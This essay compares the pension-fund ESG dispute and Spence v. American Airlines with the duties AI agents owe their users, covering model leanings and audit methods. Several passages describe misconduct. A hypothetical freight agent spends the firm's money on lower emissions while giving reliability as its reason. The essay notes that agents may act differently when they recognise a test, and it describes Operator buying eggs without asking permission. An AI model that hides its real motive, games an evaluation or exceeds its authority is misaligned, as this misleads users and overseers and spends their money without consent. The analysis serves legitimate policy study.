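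A legislature has more right than an AI developer to decide how to use public money, but a state legislature answers only to its own residents. About 31 million of the world's 8.2 billion people live in Texas. If the 5,700 dollars of harm in the freight example fell on everyone equally, Texans would bear about 22 dollars of it. Lawmakers who counted only harm to Texans would not spend 300 dollars to prevent the full 5,700 dollars of harm.

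### The freight choice under two state laws

A pecuniary-only rule and an anti-boycott rule can lead to opposite results. Suppose a city government uses an AI agent to arrange a year's freight under a contract worth more than $100,000. As before, option B costs $300 more per shipment than option A and emits 30 tonnes less carbon dioxide. The same carrier offers both options and is willing to promise that it does not boycott energy companies.

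Under a pecuniary-only rule, the agent must choose option A unless option B has some financial advantage. A contract rule like the one in Texas would allow either option, because it concerns whom the carrier refuses to serve. The city could pay extra for cleaner freight.

Now suppose a different carrier offers option B for 300 dollars less than option A. This carrier refuses to transport coal because of climate change, and will not sign the promise. Under a pecuniary-only rule, the agent would choose option B, which is now both cheaper and cleaner. An anti-boycott rule would exclude this carrier and require option A. The city would then pay 300 dollars more per shipment, and outsiders would suffer another 5,700 dollars of harm.

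A private firm that sells to Texas public bodies also faces a risk. The law's definition of a fossil fuel company includes companies that use fossil fuels, so it could cover almost any shipping line. If the firm's AI agent refused to book with a carrier because it burned too much oil, the firm might break its promise to the state without any manager knowing. The agent would be safer choosing a different carrier to keep a valuable customer, since that is an ordinary business purpose.

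## Telling a financial reason from a hidden aim

Almost everyone in the pension dispute agrees that a trustee may consider a factor that affects returns. Much of the remaining disagreement is about sincerity. A trustee who sells coal shares may expect them to lose value, or may want cleaner air and give the financial reason because it is the lawful one. The same suspicion applies to opponents of ESG investing, who also give financial reasons. Oklahoma's treasurer, for example, said that dropping managers accused of shunning oil companies could save retirees money.

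The department wants to abolish the tiebreaker partly because trustees could use it to hide other aims. But without it, a trustee could still hide them behind an optimistic forecast, so courts would still have to judge motives.

### Spence v. American Airlines

The fullest judicial attempt to tell a financial reason from a hidden aim came in a case against American Airlines. Bryan Spence, one of the airline's pilots, sued it and its benefits committee in 2023 on behalf of the members of two 401(k) plans. The plans had more than 116,000 participants and held about $26 billion, according to the *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Spence dropped an early complaint about particular funds and objected only to the plans' use of investment managers who pursued ESG goals by voting shares and pressuring companies.

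BlackRock managed about 11 billion dollars of the plans' money, much of it in ordinary index funds. An index fund's manager cannot sell a company's shares out of disapproval, so BlackRock's influence came from its votes. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, made the same point in public letters, and told companies that they must contribute to society as well as make money. In May 2021 BlackRock voted for candidates for Exxon's board whom the activist investor Engine No. 1 had nominated to push the company towards cleaner energy. Three of them won seats, and none would have won without BlackRock's votes. Exxon's share price fell after the election but soon recovered.

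American Airlines had reasons to stay on good terms with BlackRock, which owned about 5 percent of the airline's shares and $400 million of its debt. The employee who oversaw the plans' investment managers also handled the airline's financial relationship with BlackRock. He testified that BlackRock had sent the required quarterly confirmations about its votes, but then had to admit that it had not. The benefits committee never discussed BlackRock's voting until Spence sued.

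### Disloyal but not imprudent

On 10 January 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that American and its committee had breached the duty of loyalty but not the duty of prudence. Prudence depends on what other fiduciaries do, and American had done at least as much as most. It employed a leading adviser, Aon, to monitor its managers, and BlackRock's funds charged lower fees than the alternatives for at least comparable returns. Spence could not name any private plan that had dropped BlackRock over the Exxon vote. O'Connor called the result "shocking" and blamed an "incestuous" industry that sets its own standards. BlackRock, for example, was one of Aon's largest shareholders.

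The duty of loyalty depends on why a fiduciary acted, so following common practice was no defence. O'Connor found that two outside interests had influenced the committee: American's wish to please BlackRock, a major lender and shareholder, and the airline's own climate goals. One committee member testified that poor ESG disclosure could make it harder for the airline to borrow from BlackRock. Another had written approvingly that the two companies shared a concern about climate change. O'Connor did not decide which interest had mattered more.

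O'Connor accepted that a fiduciary may use an ESG factor as a means to a financial end. For example, a fiduciary might buy shares in an oil company because its spending on local schools makes a foreign government less likely to seize its oil fields. But he required a sound basis for calling a reason financial. Otherwise, he warned, an investor could mark down the 7-Eleven shops because their sugary drinks might harm customers, and call that a financial risk.

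### An injunction without a proven loss

The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2025) followed on 30 September. O'Connor awarded no damages because Spence had not proved that the plans lost money, but he issued a permanent injunction. Its main terms are:

- American may not allow votes or other stewardship for the plans that serve non-financial ends.
- At least two independent members must join the benefits committee for five years.
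- The committee must certify to participants every year that it and the plans' managers pursue only objectives based on "provable financial performance".
- American must publish its own and its managers' memberships in groups that promote ESG or climate goals.
- American may not use a manager that holds its debt, or at least 3 percent of its shares, unless it keeps the staff who handle that business relationship away from the plans.

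*Spence v. American Airlines* (Martin, Amert and colleagues, 2026) reports that O'Connor refused to reconsider on 10 February 2026 but clarified the order. American could meet the certification requirement by having managers certify their objectives under contract and hiring a consultant to check. It had 150 days to make the changes. Spence's lawyers received about $4.6 million of the $7.9 million they had requested, and Spence and the other participants received nothing. As of 23 February, American could still appeal to the Fifth Circuit.

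### Was the ruling right?

One objection is that O'Connor found liability without a loss. His summary of the law lists a loss to participants as part of a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, yet he found the breach first and asked the parties about losses afterwards. He later relied on a separate part of ERISA that allows "other equitable or remedial relief", and on an appeals court decision that he read as allowing such orders when nobody can quantify the loss. That is a reasonable answer for an order to prevent future disloyalty, though it is less convincing if the plans lost nothing.

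The inference about motive is easier to attack. BlackRock was not a defendant, and O'Connor judged its aims largely from Fink's letters and its votes. Fink also gave a financial reason in the letters, long-term growth for people saving for retirement, which O'Connor dismissed as a rhetorical device. He thought it made no economic sense for a shareholder to press Exxon to do something that would reduce its profits. But an investor with shares across the whole market might sincerely expect to gain from lower emissions, even if critics are right that it wouldn't. The major proxy advisers had also supported the rebel candidates, so a financial case for electing them was at least plausible.

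O'Connor also inferred the committee's motives from BlackRock's. He concluded that American's officials had stayed silent because they approved of BlackRock's activism or wanted to please BlackRock. Some may not have been paying attention. One did not recall serving on the committee in 2019 and 2020, and said she had not known that BlackRock managed any of the plans' money. Inattention is usually a failure of prudence, and Spence lost his prudence claim.

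The best defence of the ruling is that the duty of loyalty concerns a fiduciary's purpose, whatever the outcome. If courts waited for a provable loss, fiduciaries could misuse their votes almost freely, because one vote among thousands rarely has a measurable effect on a plan's returns. Courts can't expect confessions either, so they have to infer motives from what people say and do. O'Connor added that the duty of loyalty has to serve as a backstop when a whole industry follows the same bad practice, because the duty of prudence cannot catch it.

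This defence works well for the conflict of interest. An employee who must keep a lender happy should not also supervise that lender's work for the pension plans, whatever the lender's views on climate. The defence works less well for the finding about ESG, which depended on both doubtful inferences. *Spence* is therefore a stronger precedent for separating conflicting roles than for treating a manager's climate votes as disloyal.

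### Three ways to police motive

The simplest method is to ban the suspect factor, on the theory that motives are too hard to detect case by case. If no trustee could consider emissions, none could pass off concern for the climate as a forecast about carbon taxes. But the ban would also stop a trustee who honestly expects carbon taxes, and it wouldn't catch one who sells coal shares for the sake of the climate and cites their volatile price as the reason. The certification in *Spence* comes close to a ban. It requires managers to disclaim "DEI, ESG, sustainability, or any other nonfinancial criteria", which treats every ESG factor as nonfinancial, though O'Connor had said in January that such a factor could be financial. A cautious manager might therefore stop considering flood risk.

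A second method, which the Labor Department tried in 2008 and 2020, is to require a written financial analysis. This catches a trustee who never had a financial case. It would have helped in *Spence*, since nobody had asked BlackRock for an analysis to justify its Exxon vote. But a trustee can still satisfy the requirement by deciding first and having someone write the justification afterwards. Suppose a carbon tax would cost a company 100 million dollars. An analyst who puts the chance of the tax at 40 percent instead of 20 raises the expected loss from 20 million to 40 million, and nobody can prove either figure wrong. The requirement also makes honest trustees pay for paperwork they may not need.

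The third method is to check whether the trustee would have made the same decision without the suspected aim. Prudence law has a similar test, under which a fiduciary who fails to investigate still satisfies the duty of prudence if a proper investigation would have led to the same choice. American might have passed such a test for loyalty, because other large plans also hired BlackRock and left the voting to it. O'Connor could have replied that those plans' fiduciaries were compromised too.

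Under this test, an aim matters only if it changed the decision. Supporters of a strict sole-interest rule would object, because they regard the improper motive itself as the breach. The more serious problem for a court is evidence. Nobody can observe what American's committee would have done in 2021 without the loans and the climate goals, so a judge has to infer it with help from witnesses who have an interest in the answer.

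### The preferences AI models bring

An AI agent's training may give it preferences that its user never asked for. Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, put questions from surveys of human investors to models from five developers, 100 times each. Fund managers had rated the importance of greenhouse gas emissions to a company's long-term value at 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the models averaged 3.41. A third of the managers would not accept any loss of return to improve a company's environmental and social record, an answer that none of the models gave.

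Li and Yu say that every major model gives environmental and social performance more weight than human managers do, but their figures contradict this. Managers ranked six sources of company value from 1 (most important) to 6, and gave environmental and social performance an average rank of 5.01. GPT-5 ranked it lower, at 5.23, and Claude Sonnet 4 always ranked it last. Newer models may therefore lean less towards ESG than older ones.

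Li and Yu also examined whether the models' leanings affect the people who use them. The companies that financial analysts recommended buying had an average ESG score of 4.17 before those analysts started using AI in their reports and 4.52 afterwards. Only 59 analysts were detectably using AI, and they may have changed in other ways at the same time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Survey answers are also weak evidence of how an agent would spend money. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) tested choices closer to a real purchase. The study gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 Americans and to six models, which did each task 100 times. One task was to choose between flights with different carbon dioxide emissions. On every task, including the flights, at least some models' choices differed significantly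 from the people's.

The people were sometimes more public-spirited than the models. Three-quarters of them paid 11 percent more for a fruit basket from a farmers' market than from a chain store, while most of the models rarely did. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about current ones. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) also found large differences between models. The greenest recommended habits that could cut a person's carbon dioxide emissions by roughly 4 to 5 tonnes a year, and both Grok models ranked in the bottom third.

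In investment advice, a model's leaning can appear even when the financial evidence is balanced. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large US stocks. Every argument predicted that the price would rise or fall by 5 percent. Each model chose whether to buy or sell each stock ten times, with the arguments in a different order each time. A model scored 0 for a stock if it split its decisions evenly and 1 if it made the same decision every time. Random choices would average about 0.25. On energy stocks, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.96 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

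The score measures how strongly the model leans, but not whether it leans towards buying or selling. A strong leaning could reflect something true that the model learned about the company in training, so it is not necessarily improper. An experimenter has to change one factor at a time to find out what causes a leaning.

### Rerunning the choice

The third test suits AI agents much better than trustees because an auditor can give the same agent the same choice thousands of times, with no memory of earlier runs, and change a single fact. A trustee would remember the first hearing and know what the court was looking for. In *Spence*, one inquiry into motive took a four-day trial and cost American about $4.6 million in the other side's legal fees alone.

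Researchers already run experiments of this kind on shopping agents. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop with eight types of product and made 500 random versions of the page for each type, varying each item's position, price, ratings and labels. Moving an item from the bottom row to the top roughly tripled the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 would choose it. Telling an agent to ignore position did not reduce this effect much.

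In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels and repeated each choice with the options in a different order. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night, while the small model Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393. Five of the models nearly always picked the hotel listed first. Neither study varied a product's environmental record, but the same method would work for emissions.

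Suppose the firm's freight agent keeps booking option B, which is cleaner but costs 300 dollars more. The agent says that option B's carrier is more reliable. An auditor runs the choice 1,000 times with the real emissions figures and 1,000 times with equal emissions, keeping everything else the same. The auditor then repeats both sets after telling the agent that emissions will never cost the firm money or customers. These invented results show how often the agent picks option B:

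| | Option B emits 30 tonnes less | Emissions are equal |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the cost of emissions | 620 | 410 |
| Agent told that emissions cannot cost the firm anything | 600 | 410 |

In the first row, the emissions figures account for 210 extra bookings of option B, far more than chance would explain. At 300 dollars each, those bookings cost the firm 63,000 dollars. Reliability may explain the 410 bookings that remain when emissions are equal, but not the other 210.

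The first row does not show whether the agent's reason was financial, since the agent may have expected a carbon charge. The second row tests this by removing any chance that emissions will cost the firm money. The effect is still 190 bookings, so the agent was mostly paying for something other than the firm's financial interest. If the 600 had been 430, the remaining gap of 20 could easily have been chance, and the agent's reason would have looked financial.

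The method has limits. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites evidence that changing a price in a prompt can alter what a model assumes about features the prompt leaves out. Similarly, an agent might take low emissions as a sign of a newer, more reliable ship, so the auditor should state each carrier's reliability in every run. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which is a reason to use records of real bookings. Audits can go out of date quickly. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, Allouah and colleagues found that its preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top.

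Asking the agent to explain itself is no substitute for these tests, because a model's stated reasoning may not show what drove its choice.

The auditor can also vary the price to find out how much of the firm's money the agent will spend to lower emissions. If the agent chooses option B when the prices are equal but switches to option A once B costs 10 dollars more, it is using emissions only as a tiebreaker. If it still chooses B at 300 dollars more and has no financial reason to do so, it is spending the firm's money to help outsiders.

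## What AI agents owe their users, and how far trustee law fits them

Fiduciary law does not generally treat an AI agent as a fiduciary. A basic reason, according to Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), is that a legal agent has to agree to act under the principal's control, and software cannot agree to anything. The duties fall on the people and companies around it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot offered a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

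A pension trustee who lets an AI agent choose investments owes the beneficiaries the same duties as one who chooses investments personally. The company that supplies the agent usually owes its users less. Erickson (2026) observes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a chatbot could favour an advertiser over its user without the user's knowledge, because no fiduciary duty forbids it. Contract and consumer law still apply, though software companies commonly use their terms of service to disclaim much of their responsibility for errors.

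### Control makes a fiduciary

Under ERISA, a company can become a fiduciary without agreeing to be one. Anyone is a fiduciary of a plan to the extent that they have discretion over how it is run, control any of its assets, or give it investment advice for a fee. In *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993), the Supreme Court said that ERISA defines a fiduciary "in functional terms of control and authority". A consultant who in practice decides which funds a plan buys is a fiduciary, even if they disclaimed that role in their contract.

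The test applies to "persons", which in ERISA means people and organisations. An AI agent that controlled a plan's investments would not itself be a fiduciary, but the company that ran it probably would be.

The Department of Labor's *Technical Release 2026-01* (2026), dated 1 April, applies the test to proxy advisers. The department regards the votes attached to a plan's shares as plan assets in their own right, so an adviser that controls how a plan votes is a fiduciary. An adviser that only makes recommendations may also be one, if it meets all five parts of a test from 1975:

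- It advises on the value of securities or other property, or on whether to buy or sell them.
- It does so regularly.
- It has a mutual understanding with the plan about the advice.
- Under that understanding, the advice will be a primary basis for the plan's decisions.
- The advice will be tailored to the plan's needs.

The department thinks that continuing, tailored voting advice for a fee will ordinarily pass the test. Its argument is weakest on the test's first part, because advice on how to use a vote is not obviously advice on what the vote is worth. Lichtenstein, Remmer and colleagues note in *DOL Guidance Creates New ERISA Risks for Proxy Advisory Arrangements* that the release does not amend the regulation on share voting. A later administration could withdraw the release as easily as other guidance has been withdrawn.

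The department does not mention AI, but its definition of a proxy adviser covers anyone who sells voting advice, whatever form the advice takes. A company that sold pension plans an AI voting tool, set up for each plan and used every proxy season, could therefore be a fiduciary. It could not rely on a statement in its terms of service that the tool gives no investment advice, because the department warns that written disclaimers may not settle the matter. The developer of a general chatbot is safer. If a committee member asks the chatbot one question about a shareholder proposal, the advice is neither regular nor part of any understanding with the plan.

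The department also argues that ERISA does not override state laws that make advisers disclose non-financial advice. It reasons that no adviser may lawfully give an ERISA plan such advice, so no plan should receive the disclosure. That assumes every adviser obeys the law and knows what its advice is based on. An adviser using an AI model with a leaning from its training might give non-financial advice without realising it.

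### JPMorgan's voting system

The ESG dispute and the use of AI agents already overlap in share voting. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, announced that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at US companies. An in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ would manage the votes, analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). Banking Dive reported that the change would be complete by the end of March.

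Torrenzano (2026) argues in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that JPMorgan may be taking over the proxy advisers' role as gatekeeper. The worry is reasonable, but the move could also spread power more widely, because an outside adviser's recommendation can guide many asset managers at once, while JPMorgan's system covers only the shares JPMorgan votes. Power would become concentrated again if many managers relied on the same AI model.

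Conflicts of interest are a more immediate concern. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, recalls that the US securities regulator once suggested in letters that investment advisers could avoid conflicts by leaving votes to proxy advisers. The regulator has since withdrawn the letters. JPMorgan's bank seeks business from many of the companies whose directors its asset managers vote on, and an in-house system removes whatever protection an outside adviser offered. The bank could bias the system towards those directors with a change that clients would struggle to notice.

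Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, accepts the use of AI in share voting within limits. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports his view that a system that can carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgment. ESG Dive adds that advisers would have to make their use of AI transparent, consistent and auditable. A House bill described by Morgan Lewis would ban automatic voting on a proxy adviser's recommendations without independent review. The ban seems aimed at outside advisers, so it might not cover a manager that automatically followed its own AI, although the risk is much the same.

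These conditions concern how the AI reaches a vote. For plans under ERISA, the Department of Labor also requires that the vote's only purpose be to maximise risk-adjusted return. Suppose Proxy IQ recommends voting for an oil company to publish its emissions. JPMorgan may follow the recommendation for an ERISA pension plan if it expects publication to improve the plan's returns, but not because publication might reduce flooding in Bangladesh. An AI agent that votes such a plan's shares is therefore bound, through the company that runs it, by the strict view that only the beneficiaries' financial interests count.

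### Where the proposals place outsiders

No statute like ERISA governs most of what AI agents do, so legal scholars have proposed duties for them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) concludes that developers should train an agent to be loyal to its user except where its actions would break the law, which is close to the strict view.

Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a record player for under 500 dollars. Two sellers offer the same model, and the agent chooses the more expensive one because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favours. The user gets the right machine within budget, but Riedl and Desai regard the choice as disloyal because the agent put its own values first and the user paid more than necessary. They suggest that liability might extend to the companies that trained or deployed the agent.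 By the same reasoning, the freight agent would have to book option A, which is 300 dollars cheaper but does 5,700 dollars more harm.

Desai and Riedl give outsiders a little more consideration in their 2026 article, where they want developers to prevent conflicts of interest "while maintaining protections against actions harmful to society". But the harms they discuss, such as defamation, copyright infringement and bomb threats, are mostly illegal already. They do not say whether an agent should also avoid lawful harm, such as the emissions from ordinary freight.

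Both articles also ask agents to disclose whom they represent. This would let a restaurant accept an agent that books a table for a regular customer and refuse one that resells reservations. In March 2026 a court provisionally ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its shopping agent from using Amazon's site while concealing what it was. Disclosure helps the "third parties" of agency law, who deal with the agent and can turn it away, but not people who never deal with it, such as residents of a town downstream of a factory or people born in 2060.

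In the 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors worry about AI agents that are too loyal. A human employee may refuse to commit a crime for an employer out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent trained only to obey would have neither reason to refuse, and the article calls such agents "AI henchmen". The article proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even when a user orders them to. It also argues that a legislature could place duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person.

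This proposal is closest to the fifth view in the pension dispute, under which elected lawmakers decide which harms count. It shares that view's strength, since a developer doesn't have to impose its own morality on users. But where lawmakers have not acted, it leaves the same gap, and a law-following agent could book the dirtier freight option without weighing the harm.

Erickson would hold chatbots to a fiduciary standard and place the duties on the companies that make them. Erickson defines loyalty mainly as a ban on enriching oneself at the user's expense, which is much narrower than the sole-interest rule. An agent that spared strangers some harm without gaining from it would not obviously breach that duty. It could also refuse illegal or highly unethical requests, and Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is and whether it falls on other people. But the argument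 depends on chatbots presenting themselves as trusted advisers, so it might not cover a freight agent that silently books cargo, although that agent's decisions could do more damage.

Kolt probably gives outsiders the most consideration, through a principle of "inclusivity" that would have AI agents take account of more than one user's goals. Desai and Riedl object that anyone who tries to satisfy many groups must trade their interests against one another, and can end up unable to act without a ranking of their preferences. That is a serious problem for an agent told to consider everyone. A narrower rule, such as the tiebreaker in pension law, can supply the ranking by putting the beneficiary first.

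### What developers tell their models

Developers already make these choices in written rules for their models. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company revised it several times in 2025. Neither document has the force of law, and a model may not always behave as its developer intends.

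| | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people who are not users | Claude should weigh it, considering how likely, severe and widespread it is | Fixed limits on serious harms; where a request is unclear, the model should assume the user cares at least a little about others |
| Lawful but harmful requests | Claude should weigh the costs against the benefits, and may openly decline | The model should generally help within the limits, and should not act as an enforcer of morality |
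| Moral views the user did not ask for | Claude should avoid lecturing, and by default should not volunteer opinions on divisive political questions | The model should avoid moralising and should not steer users towards an agenda of its own |

OpenAI's assumption about users fits the third view in the pension dispute, that a delegate may act on the beneficiary's own values. England's Law Commission likewise lets trustees sometimes assume members' views without asking. The assumption does not settle the freight choice, because OpenAI's "at least a little" could mean more or less than the roughly 5 percent weight at which option B becomes worth its price. The assumption also applies only to unclear requests, so a firm that asks for the cheapest carrier should get it.

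Anthropic's approach to harm fits none of the five views. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Safety codes are public rules, which suggests the fifth view, but Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh harms that no rule covers. A US pension trustee may never weigh such harms at the beneficiary's expense. Even the English test starts from what members care about, and universal owners count harm to others only when it hurts their own portfolios.

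In practice the difference may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does uninstructed than for what a user tells it to do. In Anthropic's example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's orders. Spending 300 dollars of the firm's money on cleaner freight without being asked would fall under the higher standard. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests. Under either document, the agent would most likely book option A, perhaps after pointing out option B.

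Both companies also set a few absolute limits. For example, neither wants its models to help anyone build a weapon capable of mass killing, whatever the user's reasons. These limits protect outsiders from the worst harms without requiring the model to weigh anything. They have no counterpart among the five views, because people in the pension dispute take for granted that criminal law binds trustees and that trustees fear it.

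### An agent can ask

Agency law is a closer fit for AI agents than trust law, because an AI agent works for someone who can give it orders, while a trustee normally decides without instructions from the beneficiaries. When a principal's orders leave gaps, the agent's authority under agency law depends on what it could reasonably believe the principal had agreed to.

Desai and Riedl illustrate this with a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to choose the more expensive courier, because the manager stressed the urgency and set no price limit. The freight agent has no similar reason to spend an extra $300 to lower emissions, unless the firm has a climate policy or has paid for cleaner freight before.

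An agent can ask its user, which weakens the case for letting it weigh harms to others on its own initiative, since the person who would pay can decide. It also weakens the case for strictly banning agents from weighing those harms, because the firm, unlike a worker under ERISA, can agree to pay for cleaner freight.

Agents designed to ask permission do not always do so. OpenAI designed an early agent, Operator, to ask before any significant step, but it bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees, without asking. Desai and Riedl propose that agents explain what they are about to do, and why, before taking any step that users cannot reverse. A user who read "I chose the carrier with lower emissions, for $300 more" could stop the booking. This safeguard depends on accurate explanations, and a model's account of its own reasons may be inaccurate.

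### Users have many purposes

Courts can treat pension fund members' interests as financial because the fund exists to pay pensions. A user's instructions to a personal AI agent can't be read as purely financial. Someone who asks an agent to plan a funeral, choose a school or buy a present for a vegan friend cares about more than price, so an agent that considered only money would serve them badly.

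This strengthens the case for counting harms to others, because avoiding them may be part of what the user wants. A parent who asks for a safe, quiet car may also want one that doesn't pollute the neighbours' air. But the argument covers only harms the user cares about, and it is weaker for agents that work for businesses, because a freight department with a budget to meet has a purpose almost as narrow as a pension fund's.

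Having many purposes also makes the agent harder to check. Beneficiaries can compare a trustee's returns with the market's, but a user whose holiday is more expensive than expected cannot easily tell whether the agent chose it for comfort, safety, low emissions or a commission. Pollard's proper-purpose test would help by letting the user object that the agent had spent holiday money on a cause, even if no one could say exactly what the holiday should have cost.

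### Nobody can sue the agent

ERISA makes a fiduciary who breaches a duty personally liable for the plan's losses. An AI agent has no money to lose, and Desai and Riedl note that it is not aware of penalties in the way a person is. Because an agent cannot fear liability, there is less reason to give it a trustee's wide discretion, including over how much of a user's money to spend on strangers.

Users can sometimes sue the company behind the agent, and a large developer can pay more than most trustees. But someone who lost 50 dollars on a purchase is unlikely to hire a lawyer, and the terms of service may prevent a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl suggest testing as a partial substitute for lawsuits. Legislators could protect a developer from some liability if rigorous tests showed that it had followed good practice, for example by building an agent that avoids conflicts of interest.

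Outsiders also lose a protection when agents replace employees. A shipping clerk who learns that a carrier dumps oil at sea might refuse to book it, for fear of prosecution or out of shame. If firms replace such clerks with agents that lack these motives, the dumping becomes easier to arrange. This is a good reason to build refusals into agents, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al.) relies on it. It supports strict limits on illegal harm much better than it supports an open-ended weighing of lawful harm, since a clerk would seldom have refused an ordinary carrier because of its emissions.

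### One rule for millions of agents

Thousands of pension committees decide separately, so some of their mistakes cancel out. But an AI developer's rule applies to every copy of its agent. If the developer overestimates the harm from emissions, every copy will overpay to avoid them.

The total cost to users could be large without any of them noticing. Suppose a developer's agents spend 50 billion dollars a year for 100 million users, and a built-in preference for cleaner suppliers raises that by half a percent. Users would pay an extra 250 million dollars a year, or 2.50 dollars each. Daly complains that proxy advisers can influence companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". A developer would have even more influence without spending its own money, because its users would pay for the policy.

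Scale therefore weakens the developer's claim to authority, but it strengthens the argument from results, because a rule that covers many users can prevent harm that no single user could. In the earlier calculation, a binding rule for a billion users left even selfish users better off on average under favourable assumptions. Unlike a trustee's private motives, a developer's rule can also be published, which lets outsiders criticise it and users switch to another provider.

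Proxy advisers have faced the same tension, and they are moving away from a single policy for everyone. Braswell and colleagues report that Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, plans to stop publishing its policy guidelines from 2027. It already offers a policy that generally sides with management on environmental and social questions. An AI developer could likewise set only a default for how much agents may spend to avoid harm to others, and let users change it. The default would still matter a great deal because many users would never change it.

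### The developer's own interests

A trustee who earned a commission from the companies in a fund would have an obvious conflict of interest, but developers of shopping agents can openly earn commissions from sellers. Desai and Riedl cite a shopping service called Daydream that receives a 20 percent commission on the sales it drives. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, recommends products on a site where Amazon sells its own.

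These interests weaken the case for letting agents count outside harms, because concern for outsiders can hide those interests. Suppose the carrier behind option B pays the developer 30 dollars for each booking, and the agent tells the firm that it chose option B for its lower emissions. Option B does have lower emissions, but the firm cannot see that the commission decided the choice. The judge in the American Airlines case responded to a similar conflict by separating the two roles. A developer could do the equivalent by refusing commissions on any choice in which its agents consider outside harms.

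A developer's interests can also lead it to give outsiders too little weight. Because only users pay for the agent, a developer competing for their business has reason to let the agent ignore harms to outsiders that users would rather not hear about. This is an argument for having someone other than the developer set the minimum protection for outsiders.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents both address part of the problem. Anthropic does not want Claude to give Anthropic's interests special weight when advising people, and OpenAI bars its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. But both companies let businesses that build on their models give instructions that normally take priority over the user's. Riedl and Desai warn that a shopping platform could use this power to steer buyers secretly towards favoured sellers. Anthropic forbids businesses to turn Claude against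 users' basic interests, which would rule out fraud. It is less clear whether this rule would prohibit steering that cost each buyer an extra 25 dollars, although a human agent who did the same for a hidden commission would breach the duty of loyalty.
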